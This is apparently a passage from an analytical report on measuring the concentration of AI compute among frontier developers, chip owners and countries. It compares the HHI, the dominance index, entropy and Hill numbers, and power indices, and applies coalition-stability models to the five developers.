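The same contributions, hᵢ, also appear in contest theory. Tullock's formula gives each contestant's chance of winning as its Cᵐ divided by the sum of everyone's Cᵐ, where C is compute. With m = 1, a holder's chance of winning is its share of compute, and with m = 2 it is hᵢ. The HHI is therefore the probability that the same holder would win two independent contests with m = 1, and the dominance index D is the same probability with m = 2. Choosing between the two indices means choosing how strongly an advantage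 in compute affects the outcome.

For the five frontier developers, D is 0.27 and the HHI is 0.22. OpenAI's chance of beating all four others is 28% with m = 1, 36% with m = 2 and 55% with m = 5. SpaceXAI's chance falls from 10% to 5% to 0.3% over the same values of m.

The third measure gives a verdict on one firm instead of a score for the whole market. Melnik, Shy and Stenbacka (2008), in *Assessing market dominance*, calculate a threshold and call the largest firm dominant if its share is higher:

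Threshold = ½ × [1 − γ(s₁² − s₂²)]

If the two largest holders have equal shares, the threshold is one half. It falls as the gap between them widens, so a leader without a majority can count as dominant if no other holder is close. The parameter γ sets how fast the threshold falls. Lis-Gutiérrez says γ can reflect conditions such as barriers to entry, regulation and powerful buyers, and sets it to 1 in a spreadsheet for calculating the measure. The threshold is higher where entry is easier, because new rivals could reduce a large share.

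With γ = 1, a holder with more than half is always dominant, and one with less than about 41% never is, even if its rivals are tiny. Between those levels, dominance depends on the runner-up's share. For example, a leader with 45% is dominant if the runner-up has less than about 32%. This measure avoids the sudden jump at 50% in power indices.

The drawback is that γ is as hard to determine for AI compute as m. Barriers to entry are high because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and advanced chips are scarce, which is a reason to set γ above 1. But Google would count as a dominant owner of compute only if γ were about 15, and there is no obvious reason to choose a value that high.

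| | Developers, by use | Owners worldwide | Countries, by location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | OpenAI, 28% | Google, 25% | United States, 75% |
| Runner-up's share | Google DeepMind, 26% | Microsoft, 17% | China, 15% |
| Leader ratio | 1.10 | 1.46 | 5 |
| HHI, from 0 to 1 | 0.22 | about 0.13 | at least 0.59 |
| Kwoka's index | 0.01 | about 0.01 | at least 0.36 |
| Dominance index, D | 0.27 | about 0.3 | about 0.9 |
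| Threshold for dominance, with γ = 1 | 49% | 48% | 23% |

The five developers are much more concentrated than the owners by the HHI, but less concentrated by the leader ratio and the dominance index (D), because Google's lead over Microsoft among owners is wider than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind among developers. García Alba Iduñate suggested examining any merger that left D above 0.25, the value for four equal firms. By that standard, ownership of AI compute already deserves attention, despite its low HHI.

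### When the leader's rivals merge

The dominance index (D) differs most from the HHI when a leader's rivals merge. If one holder has 60% of the compute and four rivals have 10% each, the HHI is 3,600 + 4 × 100 = 4,000. The leader contributes 90% of that and each rival 2.5%, so D is 0.9² + 4 × 0.025², or 0.81. If the four rivals merge into one holder with 40%, the HHI rises to 5,200. The leader now contributes only 69% of it, and D falls to 0.57.

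García Alba Iduñate argues that the second situation is better, because a firm with 40% can resist the leader's attempts to drive it out of the market, while many insignificant firms can't. If the 60% leader's rivals became smaller and more numerous, the HHI would fall towards its lowest possible value for a leader of that size, while D would rise towards 1, its value for a monopoly.

Such a merger doesn't always lower the index. In another of his examples, a leader faces two equal rivals, who merge:

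| Shares before the merger | HHI before | HHI after | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 5 | 8,150 | 8,200 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 70, 15, 15 | 5,350 | 5,800 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 4,400 | 5,200 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 50, 25, 25 | 3,750 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 | 5,200 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The HHI rises in every row. D falls in the rows where the original leader remains the largest firm, and rises in the last row, where the merged firm becomes the new leader with a 60% share. García Alba Iduñate proves that if one firm has more than half of the market, any merger among the others lowers D.

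The same logic applies to compute only if a large holder can do more with each chip than a small one, which in contest theory means that m is above 1. With m = 1, the 60% holder has a 60% chance of prevailing whether its rivals are separate or united. With m = 2, merging the rivals cuts its chance from 90% to 69%, and with m = 5 from almost 100% to 88%.

The effect of a merger between rivals also depends on whether they would have cooperated anyway. If they would, as the usual quota of half assumes, the leader faces a combined 40% of the compute both before and after the merger. The dominance index instead treats the rivals as separate contestants until they merge. AI developers or states probably fall somewhere between these two assumptions.

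The leader still has a majority, at 60%, despite the lower index, and both power indices still give it a score of 1. Because the dominance index can change when the power indices don't, it is a useful complement to them for countries. Suppose that the 10% of AI supercomputer performance outside the United States and China is widely scattered, and that China forms an alliance with all of its holders. The ratio of the American share to its nearest rival's falls from 5 to 3. D falls from 0.93 to 0.82, while the HHI rises from 5,850 to 6,250 and the power indices do not change. The falls in D and the ratio are appropriate if the worry is an unopposed American lead, but the alliance would not reassure someone more worried about China.

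Among the five developers, a merger of Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI would raise D from 0.27 to 0.43, because it would create a clear leader. If Meta and SpaceXAI merged without Anthropic, the HHI would rise by more than 300 points, but D would hardly change. The merged company would be slightly larger than Google DeepMind and slightly smaller than OpenAI, so there would be three close competitors instead of two.

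### Mexico's trial of the dominance index

Mexico officially used the dominance index for almost 17 years. In July 1998 its Federal Competition Commission published rules for screening mergers. The rules considered a merger unlikely to harm competition if it met any one of four conditions: the HHI rose by less than 75 points, the HHI was below 2,000 afterwards, the dominance index fell, or the dominance index was below 2,500 afterwards. The commission wrote both indices on the scale from 0 to 10,000. It could still object in special cases, for example if the companies had taken part in earlier mergers in the same market.

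A merger that lowered the dominance index therefore passed the screen, however much it raised the HHI. Mexico's telecommunications regulator, the IFT, set out the main objection to this in 2015. Its *Nota técnica del “Anteproyecto de Criterio Técnico para el Cálculo y Aplicación”* gives the example of a market split 45, 22, 20 and 13%, in which the two middle firms merge. The dominance index falls from 4,774.5 to 4,622.1, so the merger passes. But it leaves three competitors instead of four, and the two largest are nearly equal, with 45% and 42% of the market. The IFT worried that such firms could find it easier to collude.

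For someone worried about a runaway leader, the index is right to fall in this example. The leader ratio drops from 2.05 to 1.07, and the leader's Shapley–Shubik index drops from one half to one third. But the IFT's objection does apply if the worry is that a few holders could reach a decisive advantage together. The two largest would have 87% between them after the merger, up from 67%. The dominance index is lower when the largest holders are closer in size, even where equal partners would be more dangerous together.

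If the largest firm has more than half the market, any merger that excludes it lowers the index. The IFT also stated at one point that a share above 40% is enough, but that threshold is too low. With a leader just above 40% and two rivals each just under 30%, a merger of the rivals raises the index sharply, much as in García Alba Iduñate's 40–30–30 example.

The commission's successor, the Federal Economic Competition Commission, dropped the dominance index on 14 May 2015 and kept the HHI. According to a lawyers' commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, the new commission dropped the index because it measures asymmetry between firms without a clear and precise link to economic theory, and because it may understate the risk when a merger increases a firm's market share and reduces the number of competitors.

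The second reason is essentially the IFT's objection. The first has some force in competition policy, because the HHI does have such a link. In a standard model of firms that choose how much to produce, the HHI divided by the size of the elasticity of demand equals the average markup of price over marginal cost, as a fraction of price and weighted by market share. García Alba Iduñate had offered his own theoretical support, citing work showing that a merger of small firms could raise welfare even if it reduced output. But he acknowledged that such results depend on the assumptions about how firms compete.

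The HHI's theoretical link to prices is no longer an advantage when the subject is command over compute, because chip markups don't measure decisive advantage. Both indices have a meaning in contest theory, where the HHI corresponds to m = 1 and the dominance index to m = 2, and there is no evidence that m = 1 is the better guess.

The lawyers thought the commission had no need to drop the index, since the commission treated all such indices as only a first approximation to a market's structure. They pointed to several past cases in which the HHI rose moderately above the permitted limit but the dominance index fell significantly, which supported an argument that the merger would create a competitor better able to challenge a dominant firm. They suspected that the commission wanted to prevent companies from using the index against it in court, and that it probably also wanted to match other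 countries' authorities, which apply only the HHI. The IFT knew of no other competition authority that had ever used the dominance index.

Mexico's long use of the index offers only weak evidence for or against it. The commission's reasons concern the logic of the index, and neither the commentary nor the IFT's note compares how markets developed after mergers that passed because the index fell. That comparison is needed to test whether stronger runners-up restrained dominant firms.

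The index remained in use in telecommunications, where one company dominated. Under a 2014 law, some mergers did not need the IFT's prior approval as long as a single company had more than half of the sector. To qualify, a merger had to exclude the dominant company, lower the dominance index, raise the HHI by no more than 200 points, leave the merged company with less than 20% of the sector, and not harm competition. These conditions use the dominance index where its logic is strongest, against a leader with a majority, and the limits on the HHI and on size guard against its main weakness. The IFT's example would not qualify, because no firm has a majority, the HHI rises by 880 points and the merged firm has 42%.

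When the IFT issued its own general criterion in 2016, it adopted only the HHI. Its later review, *Nota técnica del “Anteproyecto de Modificación al Criterio Técnico para el Cálculo”*, proposed to continue that policy but kept the exception for mergers under the 2014 law. Mexico replaced that law in July 2025 with the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (2025).

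## Entropy measures and what they add

Suppose someone picks one H100e at random from the compute of the five frontier developers, and you have to guess which developer uses it. The more evenly the five share the compute, the harder it is to guess. Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in a 1948 paper on communication, measures this uncertainty:

H = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + … + sₙ log₂ sₙ)

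Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is 0 if one holder has everything, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ n if n holders have equal shares. For the five developers it is 2.24 bits, a little below the maximum of 2.32 for five holders.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it from bits to an effective number, which is easier to interpret. For the developers this is 2^2.24, or about 4.7, so guessing which developer is the user is as hard as it would be with 4.7 equal developers. *SoK: Blockchain Decentralization* (Zhang, Ma and Liu, 2022) proposes the same quantity as an index of blockchain decentralisation.

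### A family of effective numbers

The Shannon effective number and the one based on the HHI belong to the same family. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, credits it to the ecologist Mark Hill, who introduced these measures in 1973 to describe the diversity of species. The Hill number of order q is:

D(q) = (s₁^q + s₂^q + … + sₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Order 0 counts the holders, whatever their size. Order 2 gives 1 divided by the HHI. At order 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the Shannon effective number. As q grows without limit, the largest share dominates and the result approaches 1/s₁, which ecologists call the Berger–Parker index. The Rényi entropy of order q is the logarithm of D(q), so it contains the same information in different units.

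*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains each Hill number as 1 divided by an average share, with the order determining the type of mean. The average is taken over every H100e, each assigned its holder's share of the total. Order 2 uses the arithmetic mean, which is the HHI. Order 1 uses the geometric mean and gives the Shannon effective number, while order 0 uses the harmonic mean and gives the number of holders. The harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean, which never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the effective number cannot rise as the order goes from 0 to 1 to 2, a point that *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) attributes to Hill.

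The next table gives the Hill numbers for the five developers and for the two invented distributions with nearly equal HHIs. One of these has a 55% holder and eighteen small ones, and the other has three holders with 35%, 35% and 30%.

| Order | What it reflects | Five developers | 55% holder and eighteen small ones | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of holders | 5 | 19 | 3 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 4.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
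| 2 | HHI | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Cubed shares | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Infinite | Largest share only | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Leinster warns against attaching too much importance to a single number, and comparing the columns shows why. The figures for the three-way split hardly change across them because its shares are nearly equal. Those for the distribution with the 55% holder fall from 19 to 1.8, which indicates one large holder among many small ones. The developers are closer to the three-way split.

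### Why small holders can hide a majority

For anyone worried about decisive advantage, Shannon entropy ranks the two invented distributions the wrong way round. It gives 5.5 effective holders for the distribution where one holder has a majority and 3.0 for the one where nobody does. Rényi entropy of infinite order gives 1.8 and 2.9, which ranks them correctly. For this pair, the ranking reverses just above order 2, the order that corresponds to the HHI.

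The many small holders cause this. The fifteen holders with 1% each have 15% of the compute in total, but they contribute 40% of the entropy and less than half a percent of the HHI. The 55% holder contributes only 19% of the entropy.

Ju and colleagues prefer entropy to the Gini coefficient because entropy reflects both the number of holders and the inequality between them. The Gini coefficient is 0 when a single holder has everything, since there is nobody to be unequal with. But the two things that entropy combines can pull in opposite directions. The Shannon effective number can be written as:

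D(1) = n × e^(−T)

T is the Theil index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal. It equals the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, using natural logarithms. For the distribution with the 55% holder, T is 1.23, so the effective number is 19 × 0.29, or 5.5. For the three-way split, T is 0.003, so the effective number is 3 × 0.997, or 2.99. Inequality lowers the first distribution's effective number much more, but that number is still higher because the distribution has nineteen holders instead of three.

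The Theil index alone would rank these two distributions correctly, but it isn't a reliable test for a majority either. Two holders with 51% and 49% have a Theil index of 0.0002, which is lower than that of the three-way split, even though one of them has a majority.

Milad, Karakostas and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains*, show that the problem has no limit. They assume that one miner has a majority share p and that the other n − 1 miners divide the rest equally. The entropy is then:

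H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(n − 1)

The last term grows without limit as n increases. If the majority miner has 55% and 6,000 equal rivals share the rest, the effective number is about 100. A high entropy, however high, therefore cannot rule out a majority holder unless the number of holders is known.

The same reasoning works for every order q above 1. If one holder has more than half, the sum of the shares raised to the power q is more than (½)^q, so D(q) must be below 2^(q/(q − 1)). D(q) is also never less than 1/s₁, so a value below 2 means that one holder has a majority. Between these limits, a majority is possible but not certain. This range runs from 2 to 4 at order 2, which matches the HHI's limits of 5,000 and 2,500, and from 2 to 2.8 at order 3. It disappears at infinite order and has no upper limit at order 1.

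If the number of holders, n, is known, a Shannon effective number above 2√(n − 1) rules out a majority. This limit is the value when one holder has half the compute and the rest have equal shares. For five holders it is 4, so the developers' figure of 4.7 shows that none of the five has a majority of their combined compute. For nineteen holders the limit is 8.5, so a figure of 5.5 is too low to rule out a majority.

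These results favour a high order, but a measure of infinite order depends only on the largest share, so it adds nothing for a reader who already knows that share. It is another form of 1/s₁, which Taagepera recommended reporting. *SoK: A Stratified Approach to Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022) suggests the corresponding entropy, called min-entropy, as an alternative to Shannon's because it is the smallest of the Rényi entropies and so gives a lower bound.

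Shannon entropy also has the practical drawback of depending heavily on the least certain part of the data. About 13% of the world's AI compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not identify individually. If these owners have 100,000 H100e each, there are about 27 of them, and the Shannon effective number of owners worldwide is about 12 (counting China as a single owner). If they have 1,000 each, there are about 2,700 of them, and the effective number is about 22. The HHI differs by less than 7 points between the two cases, and the largest share does not change.

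### Separating countries from companies

The strongest argument for entropy is that it splits neatly into a part between groups and a part within them. Economists associate this property with Henri Theil, who used it to study inequality. To locate a random H100e, you could first ask which country its owner comes from and then which company in that country owns it. The total uncertainty is the sum of the uncertainty at each step:

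H = H(between countries) + Σ S_c × H(within country c)

S_c is the share of country c, so each country's internal entropy has a weight equal to the country's share of the compute.

The five large American owners have about 14.2 million H100e, and Chinese companies have about 1.7 million, including smuggled chips. The American share of this group is 89% and the Chinese share 11%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't break down the Chinese total by company, so this example assumes that four companies hold equal shares of it.

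| Part | Calculation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two countries | Shares of 89% and 11% | 0.49 |
| Within the United States | 0.89 × 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Within China | 0.11 × 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Total | | 2.65 |

Adding entropies is equivalent to multiplying effective numbers. The example has 1.4 effective countries and an average of 4.5 effective companies per country, which gives 6.3 effective companies in total. Most of the dispersion is therefore among companies subject to the same government. Someone worried about a single company could take some comfort from the 6.3, but the relevant figure for worries about a single state is 1.4.

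The split also shows which conclusions depend on the invented data. If Beijing could direct all the Chinese companies as one holder, the part within China would be zero and the total would fall to 5.4 effective companies, but the number of effective countries would stay at 1.4.

The effective number of countries depends on the estimate of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That estimate adds about a million H100e that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad, and it counts chips from several Chinese designers besides Huawei. Replacing 1.7 million with 2.8 million in the example raises the effective number of countries to about 1.6, whether the rented chips come from the five American companies or from someone else. Across ChinaTalk's whole range, the effective number runs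 from about 1.4 to 1.8.

The HHI can also be divided by country, but less conveniently. Each country's internal HHI is weighted by the square of the country's share, so the total is 0.89² × 2,405 + 0.11² × 2,500, or about 1,950 with unrounded shares. China's internal HHI has a weight of only about 1%, although China has 11% of the compute. Treating China as one holder raises the total to about 2,030, which lowers the effective number by about 4%, compared with 14% for the Shannon version. The weights also add up to the HHI between countries instead of 1, so a shift of compute from one country to another changes the total weight on the internal HHIs.

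An analyst tracking compute over time could use the entropy split to see whether concentration rose because one country pulled ahead or because companies merged within countries. A merger of two American companies would change only the American part. But the part between countries doesn't show which country is ahead, since it would be the same if the shares were reversed, with China at 89% and the United States at 11%.

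### Entropy and the HHI in blockchain research

Blockchain researchers often report entropy alongside the HHI, the Gini coefficient and the smallest majority coalition. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) uses all four, plus the number of nodes, and calls entropy holistic because it can be divided into the number of nodes and the distribution of blocks among them.

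How closely entropy and the HHI match depends on what they measure. In *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization*, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) calculated seven measures for Bitcoin, Cardano, Litecoin, Tezos and Ethereum, counting Ethereum as two systems, before and after its 2022 change in how blocks are approved. For weekly block production, the rank correlation between entropy and the HHI was between 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 means that both rank the weeks in the same order of decentralisation. For monthly coin ownership, it was between 0.67 and 0.96 in five of the systems. For Bitcoin ownership it was −0.03, while the correlation between entropy and the number of holders was 0.98.

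Coin ownership has a long tail of addresses with tiny balances, so entropy can rise just because more people open a wallet. A list of five frontier developers has no such tail, and entropy and the Herfindahl index give similar results for it, at 4.7 and 4.5. A complete list of AI chip owners would be closer to coin ownership, with many small holders.

Ovezik and colleagues also tested whether the seven measures reflect a single underlying quantity. The measures did so in the three systems where validators stake coins. In the three that rely on mining, the number of participants followed a different pattern from most of the other measures, possibly because large miners have lower costs and keep their lead no matter how many small ones join. Economies of scale in data centres could have the same effect on AI compute. For block production, Ovezik and colleagues recommend the HHI and the smallest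 majority coalition. They warn that entropy could create a false sense of security.

Entropy doesn't always give the worse answer, though. Juodis, Filatovas and Paulavičius (2024), in *Overview and empirical analysis of wealth decentralization in blockchain networks*, studied the 10,000 largest addresses on several blockchains, including three built on top of Ethereum:

| Network | HHI | Effective number from the HHI | Shannon entropy in bits | Effective number from entropy | Smallest majority coalition |
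|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 2,760 | 3.6 | 4.02 | 16 | 2 |
| Optimism | 1,636 | 6.1 | 4.37 | 21 | 2 |
| Polygon | 1,665 | 6.0 | 5.04 | 33 | 3 |

Optimism is very slightly less concentrated than Polygon by the HHI but clearly more concentrated by entropy. The entropy ranking matches the size of the smallest majority coalition, which is two addresses on Optimism and three on Polygon. The entropy values themselves are still misleading, because Optimism's effective number of 21 suggests a widely dispersed network even though two addresses have a majority.

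Entropy makes more sense when the small participants matter most. Zhang and colleagues designed their index mainly for transactions, to show how widely people use financial applications on a blockchain, and they wanted it to rise with the number of transactions. A government that wanted to know how many universities and small companies had access to AI chips might reasonably choose entropy for the same reason.

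*Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) objects that the HHI can hide an oligopoly, because a small group of powerful validators can have a low score. Entropy does not solve this problem. Ten equal validators have an HHI of 1,000, well below the level that US authorities consider highly concentrated. When all holders are equal, every Hill number is the same, so the Shannon effective number is 10, the same as the HHI's. Whether ten is too few depends on how easily six of them could agree to act together.

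## Judging which coalitions could form and hold together

The standard power indices treat a coalition of rivals as just as likely as a coalition of partners of the same size, which is unrealistic for AI compute. Governments push some companies together and keep others apart, and two developers that together held a majority might not trust each other with it. An analyst can correct the indices by grouping some holders into fixed blocs or by limiting which holders can join together. Neither correction shows whether a majority would last once it had formed, which requires a different kind of model.

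### Companies under one government

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley–Shubik index to holders that belong to fixed blocs. His version, the Owen value, counts only the orders in which each bloc's members join consecutively. A holder's score is the fraction of those orders in which it is pivotal.

Suppose the only holders are the five large American chip owners, with 14.2 million H100e in total, and China, counted as one holder with 1.7 million. The six can join a coalition in 720 orders. The American companies join one after another in only 240 of these, because China must then join first or last.

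| Owner | Share of the six | Shapley–Shubik | Owen value, with the American companies as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft | 21% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Amazon | 14% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Meta | 15% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Oracle | 8% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| China | 11% | 0.07 | 0 |

Under the ordinary index, China has some power because it could turn a minority coalition into a majority, such as Google and Amazon, which have 46% between them. The bloc rules this out, so China's score falls to zero. The other scores are approximate, because Google, Oracle and China together fall less than 100,000 H100e short of a majority, and a small revision to the estimates could give them one.

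The Owen value assumes that members of a bloc still compete for influence inside it. This fits a case where a government forbids its companies from allying with foreign ones but otherwise leaves them alone. If the US government could direct all five companies, they would be a single holder with a score of 1, and the division among them would hardly matter.

The correction makes no difference for the five frontier developers because all of them are American. Grouping them by country would not rule out any order in which they could join a coalition.

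### Rivals that won't join the same coalition

Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, give each possible coalition a number called its cohesion, κ, which is higher for coalitions that could form more easily. Where the ordinary Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, Pitz and Ferraz make the probability of coalition S proportional to its cohesion:

Probability of S = κ(S)ᵇ / Σ κ(T)ᵇ

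The sum covers every coalition T that includes the holder. The exponent b sets how strongly cohesion matters and is 1 in the standard version. A holder's score is the probability that it is critical. If all coalitions have the same cohesion, this score equals the absolute Banzhaf index.

Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind would never join the same coalition. Any coalition that includes both then has a cohesion of 0, and every other coalition has a cohesion of 1.

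| | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each | Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, each |
|---|---|---|
| Possible coalitions that include it | 8 | 12 |
| Coalitions in which it is critical | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Score as a share of the total | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary normalised Banzhaf index | 0.286 | 0.143 |

The rivalry rules out the two larger developers' only winning pair. They remain critical in half of the coalitions still open to them, but the smaller developers gain because every remaining majority needs at least two of the smaller ones.

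The size of this effect depends on the method. Each of the five developers is critical in exactly four coalitions, so simply counting those coalitions would give each developer a fifth of the power. The smaller developers score lower in Pitz and Ferraz's version because they can join more coalitions, including many in which they make no difference.

The same method can describe a developer that no other would join. If that developer were SpaceXAI, any coalition between it and others would have a cohesion of 0, and SpaceXAI's score would be 0. Its compute would still count towards the total, so the others would still need a majority of all five developers' compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then each have a third of the power, and Anthropic and Meta a sixth each. An analyst could treat a country under strict sanctions in the same way.

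Cohesion is hard to estimate for AI developers. In earlier work on the German parliament, Lempp and Pitz derived it from the distance between parties on a left–right scale, but developers have no obvious equivalent. Contracts may offer some evidence. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX now rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, so it can at least do business with both. But a company may rent chips to a rival that it would not trust with its research. Until there is a better guide, it is safer to rule particular coalitions in or out and see how the scores change than to invent finely graded numbers.

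### Majorities that turn on their own members

A coalition that can form may not last. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, imagine a group of people with different numbers of guns. Any coalition with more than half of the guns can eliminate everyone else and take a prize, which its members divide in proportion to their guns. But members who hold more than half of the coalition's guns can then eliminate the rest and divide the prize among fewer people. Members cannot make binding promises not to do this, and people who have been eliminated cannot come back.

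A coalition is therefore stable only if no stable group inside it has more than half of its strength. This sounds circular, but it is easy to check by starting with the smallest groups:

- A single holder is always stable.
- A pair is unstable unless its members are exactly equal, because the stronger one can eliminate the weaker.
- A group of three is stable if no member is stronger than the other two combined. Two of the three could outvote the third, but the weaker of those two would be the next to go, so it refuses to take part.

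Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the model has only one outcome unless two coalitions have exactly the same strength. The weakest coalition that is both stable and strong enough to beat everyone else ends up in power. Any two majorities share at least one member, which prefers the weaker majority because its own share of the prize is larger there.

Their main example has four people with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a majority needs more than 11 and nobody has one alone. All the pairs are unstable, which leaves the groups of three:

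| Members | Combined strength | Strongest member against the other two | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 5 against 7 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 10 | 17 | 10 against 7 | No |
| 3, 5, 10 | 18 | 10 against 8 | No |
| 4, 5, 10 | 19 | 10 against 9 | No |

The three weaker people therefore eliminate the strongest. The Shapley–Shubik index suggests almost the opposite. It gives the person with 10 a score of ½ and each of the others ⅙, because the strongest person can form a majority with any one of them. The index does not reflect why nobody would accept the strongest person's offer to do so.

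The strongest person doesn't always lose. If four people have strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the only stable group of three is 4, 7 and 10, so the weakest person is eliminated.

In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on 240 people at Wuhan University. In each round, groups of four played for a prize. Three players had four votes each, and the fourth, the strong player, had seven or nine. In both cases the strong player could win with any one partner, and the three weak players could win together, as in the example with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10.

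Some groups agreed on a coalition and a division of the prize at the same time. Others chose the coalition first and divided the prize later, which required more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. In a pair with a weak player, a player with nine votes has 69% of the votes and can take the whole prize, while a player with seven has 64% and needs the partner's consent.

When agreements were binding, having nine votes rather than seven made no significant difference to how often the strong player was in the winning coalition. When the division came later, the player with nine votes was in the winning coalition significantly less often than the player with seven, and won less on average. Letting players exchange promises beforehand did not solve the problem. The experiment supports the model's central mechanism, but its conditions left little room for trust. Ke and colleagues reshuffled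 the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation, whereas AI developers deal with each other for years.

### The model applied to the five developers

The December 2025 figures can illustrate how the model works but can't predict what the companies would do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only pair with a majority of the five developers' compute, but OpenAI has 52% of the pair's total and could take over, so Google DeepMind would refuse to join. OpenAI, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI also have a majority, but OpenAI could take over that coalition too, because its 1.743 million H100e exceeds its partners' combined 1.611 million.

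The weakest stable majority is Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, with 3.194 million H100e, or 52% of the total. It is only just stable, because Google DeepMind has 1.583 million and a rise of less than 2% in that estimate would make it stronger than its two partners combined. The weakest stable majority would then include Anthropic instead of Meta.

The outcome changes four times within the 90% interval for Google DeepMind if the other estimates stay the same:

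| Google DeepMind's compute, millions of H100e | Coalition that ends up in power |
|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1.06 | Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| 1.06 to 1.32 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |
| 1.32 to 1.61 | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| 1.61 to 1.74 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |
| 1.74 to 2.55 | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |

The names in any one row are not reliable. The overall pattern is more reliable, since the largest developer is always left out and SpaceXAI, the smallest, is always included. OpenAI joins the coalition only when Google DeepMind overtakes it. In the model, a holder can even gain by giving up compute. If OpenAI gave up just over 9% of its compute, it would fall below Google DeepMind and replace it in the coalition with Meta and SpaceXAI.

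A higher quota makes pairs easier to sustain. If winning and expelling a member both require a two-thirds majority, OpenAI cannot expel Google DeepMind from a pair. But the pair is too weak to win at that quota, and if it recruited Anthropic or Meta to reach two-thirds, it could expel the new partner afterwards. The model's outcome is then a coalition of all the developers except OpenAI. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a higher quota doesn't always lead to a larger coalition, because it can also make smaller groups stable, and these can break up the larger groups that contain them.

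The elimination assumption fits AI worst, because holding a majority of compute does not let one developer switch off another's chips. The nearest equivalent is a cloud provider ending a contract. Google and SpaceX, the parent companies of two members of the predicted coalition, both rent compute to Anthropic and could in principle cut it off this way. They lack this power over OpenAI, which rents mainly from other companies.

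The assumption that nobody can make binding promises is also too strong for ordinary business, where courts enforce contracts. It is more plausible when a decisive advantage is at stake, because a company that could impose its will on everyone else could also ignore a court order to share the proceeds. Two developers might therefore manage a joint venture well and still have good reason to fear each other if the venture came close to gaining such an advantage.

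### When being needed is a protection

Theorists of international relations have studied a similar problem among states. Balance-of-power theory holds that states without a common government can preserve their independence by allying against whoever threatens to dominate. In *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, a chapter from a book first published in 1989, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (2010) reduce this to a game whose only explicit rule is that any player can overcome a weaker one. They call a system stable if every state can guarantee its own survival. A stricter condition, resource stability, requires that every state can also keep all its resources.

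In this theory, a state is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, which is a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. A threatened state can bargain by offering to complete a majority against its attackers only if it is essential.

A holder is essential exactly when its power index is above zero, so all five frontier developers are currently essential. As shown earlier, a merger of Meta and SpaceXAI would leave Anthropic with no power. Under the theory, no coalition would then need to protect Anthropic for its compute. The others might not object even if OpenAI absorbed Anthropic, since OpenAI would then have 48% and still lack a majority.

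Other states may defend an inessential state if conquering it would make the conqueror dangerous. Being essential does not protect a state if its allies need years to organise, or if a new technology lets an attacker win before they respond. Fast growth can also upset the balance, which is a particular concern for AI compute.

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) shows that systems of two to five states can be stable, even when one state's gain is always another's loss. Systems of three are the most stable in one well-defined sense. Some distributions of power also lead to peace, and the more stable of these distributions are unequal.

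Wagner credits Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with observing that a threatened state can sometimes survive by giving one of its attackers just enough resources to bring that attacker to exactly half of the total. The attacker then has as much as all the other states combined, so neither side can defeat the other and the fighting stops. This works only if the other attackers have no chance to make a counteroffer.

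This changes the result for strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. If the three weaker parties threatened the strongest, it could give 6 units to the party with 5. That party would then have 11 of the 22 units, or half, compared with 5/12, or 42%, as a member of the coalition of three. The strongest would survive with 4. Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model has no such transfers, so the strongest party is eliminated even though it is essential. The two theories therefore differ mainly in whether a threatened party can offer its attackers something before it is eliminated. AI developers can transfer compute fairly quickly by renting it out, but an attacker might doubt that the owner would honour the contract once the danger had passed.

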